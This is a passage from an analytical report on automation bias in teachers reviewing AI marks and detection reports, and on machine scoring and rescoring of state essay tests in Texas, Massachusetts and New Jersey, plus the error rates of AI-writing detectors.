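Each teacher marked one invented piece of work, and no student's result depended on it. Teachers only had to count the correct parts and give two marks for each, so they didn't have to find the error. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the correct answer is obvious and reviewers only have to act on it.

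Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to catch subtle ones. That seems plausible for a long essay, where a reviewer has to judge the whole argument before doubting the mark. But they acknowledge that a harder task could prompt teachers to think more independently, and their experiment can't settle this. It also didn't vary the size of the error or test a mark just below a pass, where a teacher might take more care.

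All the suggested marks were wrong, so the experiment also can't show whether teachers can tell a wrong mark from a right one. A reviewer who changed every mark by three points in the right direction would have looked perfect here, but might have made hundreds of correct marks wrong in a real exam.

### The same paper with four detection reports

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, tested a different kind of output, an AI-detection report. They recruited 214 university teachers through a Chinese survey platform and teacher communities. Each teacher saw a report from an invented tool called AcademicCheck, which put the "AI content" of a course paper at either 7 or 87 per cent, and then read the paper. All the teachers read the same paper, an ordinary piece in Chinese about online education. Half of each group also saw four stock sentences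 in the paper marked in red, with wording suggesting that the sentences needed a closer look.

| Report | Mark out of 100 | Logical structure (1–7) | Belief that AI wrote or helped with it (1–7) | Inclination to intervene (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red | 73.3 | 4.49 | 2.23 | 3.40 |
| 7%, red | 71.9 | 4.37 | 2.92 | 3.72 |
| 87%, no red | 60.6 | 3.53 | 5.93 | 4.89 |
| 87%, red | 51.6 | 2.89 | 6.35 | 5.66 |

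Raising the percentage shown in the report from 7 to 87 lowered the average mark for the same paper by almost 13 points without red sentences and by about 20 with them. The red sentences made little difference at 7 per cent, but lowered the mark by another nine points at 87. With a pass mark of 60, the average result would have gone from a comfortable pass to a clear fail.

Some of this drop may be a reasonable response. Marks are supposed to reward a student's own work, and a teacher who believes a machine wrote the paper has grounds to give less credit for originality. The teachers had little else to go on, since they didn't know the student and had seen no drafts. The weight a detection report deserves depends on its accuracy, but few people would treat 7 and 87 per cent as equivalent.

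The lower ratings for logical structure are much harder to justify, because whether an argument is clear and its sections fit together doesn't depend on who wrote it. The average rating fell from 4.49 to 3.53 without red sentences, and from 4.37 to 2.89 with them. The ratings for originality, language and structure were so closely related that teachers may have formed one general impression and applied it to all three. That would explain why the structure ratings fell, but suspicion about the author would still have changed how teachers judged the argument.

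The effect of the red sentences also suggests bias. When the report showed 87 per cent, adding them raised teachers' belief that AI was involved by only 0.42 points on the seven-point scale but lowered the mark by nine points out of 100. Belief had little room to rise because it was already near the top of the scale, but a few stock phrases in red are still weak grounds for such a large deduction.

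Even a teacher with good reason to suspect AI use should be cautious about lowering the mark. Suspected misconduct calls for an investigation in which the student can respond, but a student who receives 52 instead of 73 may never learn that a detection report influenced the mark. The teachers who saw the higher percentage were also more inclined to ask for revisions or an explanation of how the student had written the paper, so a student could lose marks before getting a chance to explain.

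Du and colleagues describe the percentage as an anchor, but an anchor would have pulled marks towards it. Teachers instead gave lower marks when the report showed 87 per cent than when it showed 7 per cent, so they were responding to what the percentage meant. The experiment doesn't show that they gave the report extra weight because it came from software. Testing that would have required another group who heard the same suspicion from a colleague. The experiment also had no group without a report, so some of the difference could come from the 7 per cent report reassuring teachers.

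These effects would probably be smaller in practice. Most real reports are less extreme than 7 or 87 per cent, only 16 of the teachers had used a detection tool before, and nobody independently checked that the paper was of average quality. The researchers also excluded 18 of the original 232 participants. They treated some response patterns as potentially contradictory, including a high quality rating from a teacher who had seen the 87 per cent report and strongly suspected AI. But a teacher could reasonably believe that AI had written a good paper, and excluding such teachers would make the effect look larger. The exclusions were too few to account for the whole drop.

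### Marking before seeing the output

Du and colleagues recommend that teachers judge a paper's quality before they open the detection report. This should prevent the report from influencing the first mark, but their experiment did not test whether it does.

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a field experiment in Ghana that used a similar procedure with real decisions. The researchers worked with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in disadvantaged rural schools. Its evaluators gave each applicant a mark from 1 to 5 on each of six questions, and applicants with a total of 18 or more went on to an interview. For some of the 697 applications, the evaluators entered a mark for each answer, then saw GPT-4's mark and entered a final mark.

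The evaluators' first marks matched GPT-4's about a third of the time. When they differed, the final mark still differed from GPT-4's in over 80 per cent of cases. The researchers call this overriding the algorithm, but the figure includes evaluators who moved part of the way towards GPT-4's mark, for example by changing a 2 to a 3 after seeing that GPT-4 gave a 4.

The contrast with the Greek teachers suggests that marking first may prevent anchoring, but does not prove it, because no group in Ghana saw GPT-4's mark before choosing their own. The evaluators were also trained, used a detailed mark scheme and knew that their marks affected real applicants.

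Because the evaluators rarely changed their minds, they could not gain much from good advice, and their screening may have been less effective as a result. Interviewers who did not know how anyone's essays had been marked decided who received an offer. Applicants screened only by GPT-4 were 84 per cent more likely to get an offer than applicants screened only by people. When evaluators saw GPT-4's marks, the offer rate did not improve significantly. Part of GPT-4's advantage may come from its more generous marks, which would have sent more applicants to interview.

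Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer therefore has to know when a model is more likely to be right to benefit from its marks.

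An exam body could have the marker and the model work independently, with a second person settling wide differences. The first marker would then not have to judge whether the model's mark is right, but this would take more staff time than showing the model's mark to a single reviewer.

The Ghana experiment also shows evaluators responding to suspected AI use without a detection report. At first they gave higher marks to essays that the researchers classified as machine-written, but they became stricter with these essays as they read more applications, which halved the advantage. The marking criteria did not mention AI use, so some applicants may have lost marks under an unannounced rule.

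### Explanations and confidence labels

A model's reasons might help a reviewer spot a mistake, but they might also make a wrong mark more convincing. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, tested this with 14 experienced teachers and a system that marks short maths answers by primary school pupils in Singapore. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, an education technology company. The teachers could mark each answer themselves or look at the system's mark, which was labelled as high or low confidence. The system also gave either a short summary of its reasons or a detailed explanation with the marking guideline and each step.

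The teachers accepted 84 per cent of high-confidence marks that came with a detailed explanation and 73 per cent of those that came with a summary. The table shows how well they distinguished right marks from wrong ones when they chose to look at the system's mark.

| Explanation | Confidence label | Wrong marks changed | Right marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | High | 57% | 95% |
| Detailed | Low | 62% | 86% |
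| Summary | High | 64% | 87% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 64% |

Teachers kept more of the system's correct marks when it gave detailed explanations, but they also kept more of its incorrect ones. They were least likely to correct an error when the system gave a full explanation and its stated confidence was high. In interviews, some teachers said that the mark seemed trustworthy because the system was using the correct guideline, but a system can quote the correct guideline and still misapply it.

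The researchers favour detailed explanations for high-confidence marks, partly because a teacher's decision to change a mark was then a stronger sign that the mark was wrong. They measured this with a likelihood ratio:

LR = share of wrong marks changed ÷ share of right marks changed

The ratio was about 11.5 for detailed explanations and 4.6 for summaries. But it can rise because teachers change fewer right marks, even if they also correct fewer errors. A developer looking for faults in the system would want a high ratio, but the share of wrong marks that teachers change matters more for a student with a wrong mark.

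The low-confidence label was not a very precise warning. Compared with the high-confidence label, it raised the share of wrong marks that teachers changed by only five percentage points. It also raised the share of right marks they changed, by nine points with detailed explanations and 23 with summaries.

In the earlier invented example, a filter flags 2,500 answers, 480 of them with wrong marks. If reviewers did as well as these teachers did with low-confidence marks and detailed explanations, they would correct about 300 errors but change about 280 right marks to wrong ones. With summaries, they would correct about 330 errors and change about 730 right marks to wrong ones. The true rates could be quite different, because these come from only 14 teachers, who chose which of the system's marks to look at.

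The teachers rated the summaries slightly higher for trust and ease of understanding, but accepted more marks when shown the detailed explanations. Asking them which display they trusted would not have revealed which one made them less likely to correct an error.

### Trials of explanations, training and biased assistants

Members of the Greek team have registered three further experiments. The registry entries describe designs and do not report results.

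Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers to mark several short pieces of work. For each piece, a teacher would see no suggested mark, an AI mark, or the same AI mark with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks would be wrong. Unlike the first Greek experiment, this design includes marking without a suggestion, so it could show how far a suggested mark moves teachers from the mark they would otherwise have given. But it includes no marks from colleagues, so it can't show how much of that movement is specific to AI.

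The second trial, described in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), would test an eight-week training course for 1,200 primary and secondary teachers. Half would start later and serve as a comparison group. In the last three weeks, half of those who started first would learn to check AI outputs for errors and bias, while the others would learn about digital tools that don't use AI. All of them would then mark work alongside AI suggestions of varying strictness. Because the final test comes at the end of the course, it could show whether the training works at first but not whether teachers are still as careful a year later.

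Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers a real handwritten script, with the student's name varied at random. The teachers would mark it without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The experiment could show whether an assistant reduces bias linked to students' names or adds harsher marking on top of it.

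### Should rules rely on human reviewers?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that most depend on oversight that people often cannot provide. If reviewers fail to catch errors, requiring a review can make a faulty algorithm seem safe and shift the blame to whoever approved its output. Green proposes requiring public bodies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the body adopts the system.

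The experiments on teachers support Green's doubts that oversight can be assumed to work. Greek teachers with the correct answers in front of them corrected about half of a harsh error and less than half of a lenient one, and the Singapore teachers changed more than half of the wrong marks they looked at. These results are a reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a mark is right, but they don't show that schools would be better off without reviewers.

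An exam body could gather the evidence Green asks for by planting known wrong marks among those its reviewers check, then correcting them before it releases results. The planted errors should include both lenient and harsh marks, some of them close to a grade boundary. The exam body should also decide in advance what share of the errors reviewers must catch and how many correct marks they may wrongly change. Otherwise, it could declare the reviews adequate whatever the test finds.

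## State tests marked largely by machine

Texas, Massachusetts and New Jersey let scoring engines give the final mark on most of the written answers in their state school tests. England's rule against AI as the sole marker would not allow this. The three states' records show how people find errors that no researcher has planted, and who has to pay to get them corrected.

### How Texas marks an essay

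Texas uses the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) to test students in grades 3 to 8 and in some high school courses. Each reading test includes two short written answers and an essay. A marker gives the essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for language. The student receives the sum of two markers' scores, or double one expert's score, so the essay is worth up to 10 points.

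The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the agency prepares to score new questions. Students first answer the questions in trials that do not affect their results. Educators choose answers that illustrate each score, and human markers must show that they can apply the scoring guide before they mark anything. The scoring engine learns from trial answers that people have scored. The agency then tests it on other marked answers, where it must agree with people as often as people agree with one another.

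The engine has marked STAAR answers since December 2023. It scores every answer on the English-language tests, while people mark all the Spanish ones. At least a quarter of the English answers then go to human markers, including a random tenth, answers with unusual features, and answers for which the engine's confidence is in the lowest tenth. The markers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence theirs, and their score replaces it.

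Shortly after the tests, Cambium Assessment, which runs the engine, retrains it on a sample of the new answers marked by people. The retrained engine scores every answer again, and people mark any that either version flags. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, people marked 28.2 per cent of nearly 9.7 million answers in that spring's reading tests, and the engine alone marked the rest. For essays, the human share ranged from 24 per cent in grade 10 to 38 per cent in grade 5.

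The engine gives an essay a zero, without a person reading it, if it is blank, has eight words or fewer, is mostly in Spanish, or copies at least 80 per cent of its text from the passage or the instructions. In spring 2024, these and similar rules applied to about 10 per cent of essays, or some 320,000, and to nearly 16 per cent in grade 3. Most of these essays probably deserved a zero. But the size of the random sample suggests that it left them out. If so, nobody measured how often the rules were wrong, for example about a student who quoted the passage at length to support a short argument.

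### What kind of model Texas uses

Cambium trains two models for each essay question and criterion. They use measures of spelling, grammar, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with measures of meaning. One learns to predict the first human marker's score and the other learns to predict the second's. Each model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the engine uses these to calculate the probability of each total. For a language total of 2, the calculation is

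P(total = 2) = P₁(0)P₂(2) + P₁(1)P₂(1) + P₁(2)P₂(0)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities. The most probable total becomes the student's score. Suppose the first model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A total of 2 then has a probability of 0.39, and a total of 3 has a probability of 0.33. The student gets 2, although by the engine's own calculation some other total is more likely than not.

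The Texas Education Agency's technical report calls one of the two models "classical". The Florida Department of Education's *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023) describes Cambium's engine, as Florida planned to use it, in more detail. The engine combines a classical model with a language model that the developers train further on answers to each question. Texas probably uses the same combination, since it has the same supplier and also pairs two models, but the Florida document doesn't prove it.

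The Texas engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it assigns one of a fixed set of scores and does not write text. Texas officials give a weaker reason, that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next, according to a Texas Tribune report carried by the San Antonio television station KSAT. The model behind a chatbot doesn't normally change with each answer either. The Texas Tribune (2024) also reported during the April 2024 tests that the engine would always defer to its original programming. After those tests, Cambium retrained every model on students' new answers and used the new versions for the final scores. Retraining makes sense if students write differently in a real test than in a trial, but it means the final scores did not come from the version the state had approved beforehand.

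### How closely the engine matched people in 2024

Before adopting the engine, the agency ran it on answers from spring 2023 that people had already marked. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* reports that the engine met the agency's criteria. The random sample from spring 2024 is better evidence because it comes from live use and includes about 290,000 essays.

On the ideas scale, which runs from 0 to 6, the engine and the human markers gave the same score to between 49 and 59 per cent of essays, depending on the grade. They differed by two points or more on 7 to 13 per cent. Quadratic weighted kappa was still high, at 0.86 to 0.92.

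Human markers also disagreed with one another. Two people, each scoring from 0 to 3, agreed on the ideas score for 60 to 69 per cent of essays. The engine's two models each matched a person about as often, or slightly more often. Agreement was also similar for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and white students, for poorer students and for students still learning English. This comparison would not reveal any bias the human markers had.

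The engine's average scores were close to those given by people, except in grade 3 language, an exception that may matter for later complaints. People gave the top language score to 16 per cent of grade 3 essays, compared with 9 per cent for the engine. The engine's average was 1.39 out of 4, and the average for people was 1.54. This gap was within Cambium's limit, but a third-grader who lost a point for language could still have fallen short of the next performance level.

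The check on doubtful answers seems to work fairly well. Cambium trains a separate model to predict when the engine's score will differ from a person's. On the essays this model flagged, the engine's score for ideas matched the human score only 33 to 50 per cent of the time. The two people who mark each flagged essay also disagreed with each other more than usual, so the human score was less certain too. The engine probably did somewhat better on the unflagged essays, which were easier, than the random sample suggests, because that sample includes doubtful essays.

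### Two routes to a second reading

STAAR has four performance levels: did not meet, approaches, meets and masters. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored the essay of any student whose reading total is within one point of the next level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a new law, House Bill 8, requires people to do this rescoring from the 2027–28 school year, and that the agency started early. Different tests will replace STAAR that year but keep an automatic rescore, according to Region 4 Education Service Center's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026).

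The automatic process leads to many second readings. Northside, a district in San Antonio, told KSAT that it affected 23 per cent of the district's reading tests in grades 3 to 8. But the process covers only students just below a level, such as those one point short, so it doesn't catch an overgenerous essay score that has just lifted a student to the level.

A parent can raise a concern, but only the school district's testing staff can request a second reading. A person then rescores the answer. If the score doesn't improve, the district pays $50, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*.

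The state received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with Dallas's own account, reported in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, that it alone sent in 4,600 tests that year. The two counts may cover different subjects or test dates, but the rise from 2024 to 2025 is uncertain until someone explains the difference.

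Requests nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, but that increase doesn't measure a change in the engine's accuracy. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability told the Texas Tribune, KSAT's source, that superintendents had talked to one another and more districts had learned about the process. Essays also became easier to check because, from spring 2026, the Texas Education Agency (2025) let districts download students' written answers for a whole school or district at once.

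### What the rescore figures leave unknown

The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the 2026 reviews, about twice as many as the year before. If all of these came from requests, about one request in five succeeded, compared with roughly three in ten in 2025. The automatic rescore may explain part of the drop in the success rate, because it had already covered many students close to a performance level.

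One in five is not an estimate of the engine's error rate, because districts chose which tests to send and had a financial reason to choose those whose scores were most likely to go up. The published total also counts only increases, so it doesn't show how many scores were too high.

Some scores would rise on re-marking even if the first score was as sound as the second. In 2024, two human markers gave different scores for ideas on between 31 and 40 per cent of essays. If half of those differences were upwards, a new marker would have raised the ideas score on roughly 16 to 20 per cent of randomly chosen essays. The comparison is rough, because the final score combines two markers and two criteria, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement between markers could account for much of the statewide success rate. That explanation is less convincing for Dallas in 2025. ATPE's *STAAR rescoring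 issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* reports that 85 per cent of the third-grade tests the district sent in came back with higher scores. The statewide figure for third grade at that point was 70 per cent. These were selected tests and a different essay question, but grade 3 was also where the engine had given top language scores less often than people a year earlier.

Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had given 58 per cent and people had given 42 per cent. This doesn't show that the engine was more likely to make mistakes, because the published figures don't include how many of the rescored answers it had originally marked. The table shows what the same 13,300 increases would mean under three assumptions, treating each request as one answer.

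| If the engine had first marked this share of the rescored answers | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 70% | 17% | 29% |

The engine marked about 70 per cent of all essays in 2024. If the rescored answers had the same mix of human and machine marking, rescoring raised human markers' scores more often than the engine's. This wouldn't show that people are worse markers, because the engine passes them the answers that are hardest to score. A fair comparison needs randomly chosen essays, which Texas already has in its random sample. Publishing the sample's results every year, including the zeros, would give better evidence than the rescore figures.

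### The agency's case and the districts' case

Agency spokesperson Jake Kobersky says that marking the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Results would also reach districts later. Divided among the 3.2 million students who took reading tests in spring 2026, the extra cost would be about $5 or $6 each. This is about a tenth of the fee for an unsuccessful rescore, though the state would have to pay it every year.

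The agency also says that scores changed for fewer than 0.5 per cent of written answers on the reading tests. But nobody reread most of the other answers, so this figure would be just as low if a tenth of all the scores were wrong and districts had asked about only a few of them. The comparison with human markers in the random sample is better evidence of the engine's overall accuracy.

Complaints from districts began with the first machine-marked tests in December 2023, when many more students than usual received zeros for their writing. Officials gave other explanations, including the large number of students retaking the test. A group of districts later sued, arguing that AI scoring undermined the validity of the results, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said that one year of high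 rescore rates might be an outlier, but that she considered two years a pattern.

About 44 per cent of the tests Dallas sent in for rescoring came back with higher scores in 2024, about 35 per cent in 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. The district picks the tests, so these figures don't measure the engine's accuracy across Dallas, but they do show that district staff can find several thousand tests each year of which a third or more get a higher score from a second reader. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the growth in requests as a sign that educators who read the essays increasingly disagree with the scores, whether a human or the engine gave them. In line with her interpretation, 42 per cent of the increases corrected scores from human markers.

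The agency and the districts are partly talking about different things. The engine's scores can match human scores well on average even when thousands of students have a score that another reader would raise. These students are a small share of those the agency tests, but the districts know them individually.

### What a point can change

One or two points can take a student from failing to passing. Matney says this could decide whether a student graduates or has to do hours of remedial work in the next grade.

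STAAR results also affect schools, because Texas rates schools and districts from A to F largely on how many students reach each STAAR level. If one school fails for five consecutive years, the state can take over the whole district, which may mean replacing its elected board. Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescores together raised the ratings of five of its schools in 2026, one from D to C and four from C to B, before the state published the ratings.

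These stakes influence which essays get a second reading. One district told the Texas Tribune that it sent tests scored two points below a level, because the state was already rescoring those one point below. Northside used modelling to identify schools where more rescores might help, then sent 60 tests from one school, and three students moved up a level. North East, also in San Antonio, looked at several students' scores and sent no tests, because it didn't expect rescoring to improve the scores or its schools' ratings.

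All of this is rational, but it directs attention to students whose results affect a rating. Suppose the engine wrongly deducts four points from one student's essay, leaving the student six points short of the next level. It wrongly deducts one point from another student's essay, leaving that student two points short. The second student is more likely to get a new reader, even though the first suffered the larger error.

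### Massachusetts and the essay that went from 0 to 6

Massachusetts officials began looking into machine marking in 2018. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) presents faster results as the main attraction. By 2025, an engine trained on human-marked essays was scoring the essays in the state's MCAS tests, and people also scored 10 per cent of them as a check.

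Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) describes how a scoring error was found that summer. The state sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July, during this period, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Assistant superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

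The district's report reached the state education department, and Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also rechecked the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches. It said a temporary technical issue had caused the errors and was resolved in early August. Families usually get their full reports in the autumn, so most probably never saw the wrong scores.

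The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The department said this averaged one or two students per district, but 1,400 divided by 145 is almost ten. The larger number makes it more surprising that a single teacher reported the problem.

It's also surprising that the routine check didn't catch the problem. If people reread a random tenth of all the essays, they should have come across about 140 of the faulty ones. Some of their scores would presumably have been far from the engine's, as in Lowell. But 140 essays are only about 0.2 per cent of the 75,000 in the check. In Texas, the engine and a person differ by two points or more on at least 7 per cent of essays. If Massachusetts is at all similar, the faulty essays would hardly have changed the average agreement, and staff who watched only that average could have missed the problem.

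It's also possible that the sample wasn't random, that people reread the essays too late, or that someone noticed large gaps between the scores and treated them as ordinary disagreement. The department's brief explanation doesn't establish the cause. Whatever it was, a state can guard against a fault like this by having someone investigate every extreme gap, such as a 0 from the engine and a 6 from a person. If the problem really was temporary, tracking the scores hour by hour might also have exposed it, because the wrongly scored essays would have been bunched together.

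Crocker-Roberge similarly suggested that checking 10 per cent might not yet be enough for high-stakes results. A bigger sample would help find rare faults only if someone looks at individual essays in it. According to the newsletter ClassCloud, she then read nearly 1,000 essays and found that students had lost points for quoting the passage without quotation marks. A newsletter is weak evidence, but if the account is accurate, there may have been a second problem that was neither temporary nor technical.

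### New Jersey's new tests

From around 2016, one person and one software engine marked each piece of writing in New Jersey's state tests, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart, according to Jeffrey Hauger, who ran the state's testing at the time. In 2025, an engine alone scored about 90 per cent of the essays.

In spring 2026 the state introduced adaptive tests, in which a student's earlier answers determine which questions come next. Cambium, which also supplies Texas, has a two-year contract worth $58.7 million. It trained its marking engine, which officials say is not generative AI, on human-marked answers from practice tests taken the previous autumn. In its proposal, Cambium expects people to mark 25 per cent of the written answers, including unusual and borderline ones, as in Texas. If it is right, people will mark a larger share than they did the year before,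 although news coverage presented the change as a move towards AI.

Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reread the writing of every student who fails a machine-marked test. This would include more students than Texas's automatic rescore, which covers only students within a point of the next level. The case for it is strongest for the test taken by high school juniors, because it counts towards graduation.

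The State Board of Education set the graduation score on 5 August 2026 and the other performance levels on 9 September, and the first score reports followed on 17 August and 18 September, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports*. Students' scores can't by themselves show how often the engine was wrong. Comparing pass rates with those of 2025 wouldn't help either. The New Jersey Department of Education (2026) says the adaptive tests use a new scale and the old pass marks no longer apply, so the effects of harsher or more lenient marking would be mixed up with those of the new test. A report like the one Texas published for spring 2024 would allow outsiders to judge the engine.

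### Who finds the errors and who can afford to contest them

In Massachusetts and Texas, complaints about individual scores came mostly from people who knew the students or had read their work. The Lowell teacher could compare an essay's score with what they knew of the child's writing, which no one at the contractor could do. Texas districts had to organise similar reading on a large scale and then decide which cases were worth spending $50 on.

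The fee makes it expensive to request many rescores. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, a district near San Antonio, requested 597 in 2026, and 144 scores changed. If every change was an improvement, the district owed $22,650 for the rest, or about $157 for each score raised. Only 11 of its 145 requests for high school English led to a change, at roughly $600 each. Dallas, which had a higher success rate, paid a little under $100 per improved score. These figures exclude the hours that staff spent reading essays.

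Even Dallas, which has about 139,000 students, said it had limited its earlier requests because of the fee. A small district has less money and fewer people to do the reading. More than 250 districts and charter school networks sent requests in 2026, and nearly 90 per cent of them had at least one score raised. Texas has about 1,200 districts and charter systems, so roughly four-fifths sent none. Some may have checked and been satisfied, as North East was, but others may not have checked. A family in one of these districts can't go to the state directly.

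The automatic rescore removes this inequality for students within a point of a level, because nobody has to ask or pay. Officials from some districts said it had also freed money to request more rescores for other students.

In Massachusetts, one teacher's report led the contractor to search for similar errors, and 1,400 students benefited, nearly all in places where nobody had complained. A Texas rescore, as the agency describes it, settles only one student's score. If a district sent in 50 essays that had all lost points for the same bad reason, students elsewhere with the same problem would gain nothing unless someone at the agency or at Cambium looked for the pattern.

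Texas has shown it can correct scores without waiting for complaints. In its annual review in 2026, experts rechecked very short typed answers, such as a single word or number, which the scoring engine does not mark, and decided, for example, whether to accept "ferst" for "first". Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* reports that about 27,200 students gained credit, twice as many as after that year's rescores of longer answers, and that no student lost any. No district had to apply or pay. This kind of review is far easier for single words than for essays, because one decision about "ferst" applies to every identical answer, while someone has to read each essay.

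## Misconduct flags, safety alerts and machine reading of applications

Schools and universities also use software to judge whether a student's writing looks machine-written, suggests danger or makes a strong application. Someone who doubts an exam mark can reread the essay, but rereading may do little to settle these other judgments. They can still lead to a misconduct case, a visit from the police or the loss of a university place.

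### What a detector's percentage means

An AI-writing detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict each next word, and low burstiness, meaning that the sentences vary little. A detector returns only a label and a number. It has no source to show, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so nobody can check its result the way a teacher can check a plagiarism checker's, by looking at the source that the student copied.

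Turnitin, which many universities use, gives an AI-writing score that shows how much of a text the software classes as machine-written. A score of 40 per cent is easy to misread as a 40 per cent chance that the student cheated. Other detectors do give a probability, but it doesn't account for how common cheating is in that student's class.

Some reports also highlight the suspect sentences. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research on texts that people and a language model wrote together. Detectors did poorly when the segments were short, when authorship alternated often, and when people had edited the machine's sentences. Highlighting is therefore weak evidence of who wrote any one sentence.

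### Why a low error rate can produce many wrong accusations

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest essays that it flags. A student facing an accusation needs a different figure, the share of flags that are wrong, which depends on how many students cheated. In an invented example, 10,000 students each submit an essay, and the detector flags 80 per cent of the machine-written essays and 1 per cent of the honest ones.

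| Machine-written essays | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 99 | 55% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes between the rows. When few students cheat, there are simply fewer right flags to set against them. In general,

share of flags that are right = ms ÷ (ms + (1 − m)f)

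where m is the share of essays that a machine wrote, s is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the false-positive rate.

Students also submit many essays. If the errors were independent, an honest student who submitted 30 essays during a degree would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag. In practice, the errors probably depend on how a student writes, so some students would face several accusations and most would face none.

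AI use may no longer be rare, however. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* gives an estimate that, if correct, means most flagged work would involve AI, although the estimate seems to come from detection software. It also warns that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed, and detectors can't tell permitted use from cheating. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 students use AI against the rules, another 3,000 use it in ways their course allows, and the detector flags 80 per cent of both groups. It would flag 2,865 essays in total, including the 65 flagged wrongly among the other students. About 98 per cent of the flagged essays would involve AI, but only 14 per cent would involve misconduct.

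### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of detector bias against second-language writers is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on Chinese students' essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as machine-written but almost none of the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* attributes a figure of nearly 98 per cent to a single detector, but in the original paper that is the share of TOEFL essays flagged by at least one of the seven.

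The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors misclassified far fewer of the edited essays. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors misclassified more of them. A second-language student who wrote alone was therefore more likely to have an essay flagged as AI-written than one who had polished it with ChatGPT.

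These detectors are now old, and newer ones may do better. Turnitin, assessing its own product, reported that false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that a gap in detector scores between groups need not come from second-language writers' English, because these writers may also differ from others in subject, discipline and personal habits. The study therefore compares academic texts with edited versions of the same texts, which keeps the author and the content constant.

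When a detector wrongly flags honest work more often in one group than another, the chance that a flag is wrong also differs between them. Suppose the detector in the table wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest essays by second-language writers, and 5 per cent of these students cheat. Of every 1,000 essays they submit, it would rightly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so 70 per cent of their flags would be wrong. For the other students, the figure would still be 19 per cent, but a misconduct officer would see the same report in both cases.

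*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that people, as well as detectors, mistake autistic students' writing for a machine's. A lecturer who rereads a flagged essay and finds the style robotic may be reacting to the same features as the software, so the lecturer's opinion adds less evidence than it seems to.

### What counted as evidence at Australian Catholic University

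Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. The US radio station Y94 (2025) gives these figures in its summary of an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which drew on internal documents. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating them. ACU used Turnitin's detector, although Turnitin warns universities not to act against a student on the detector's results alone.

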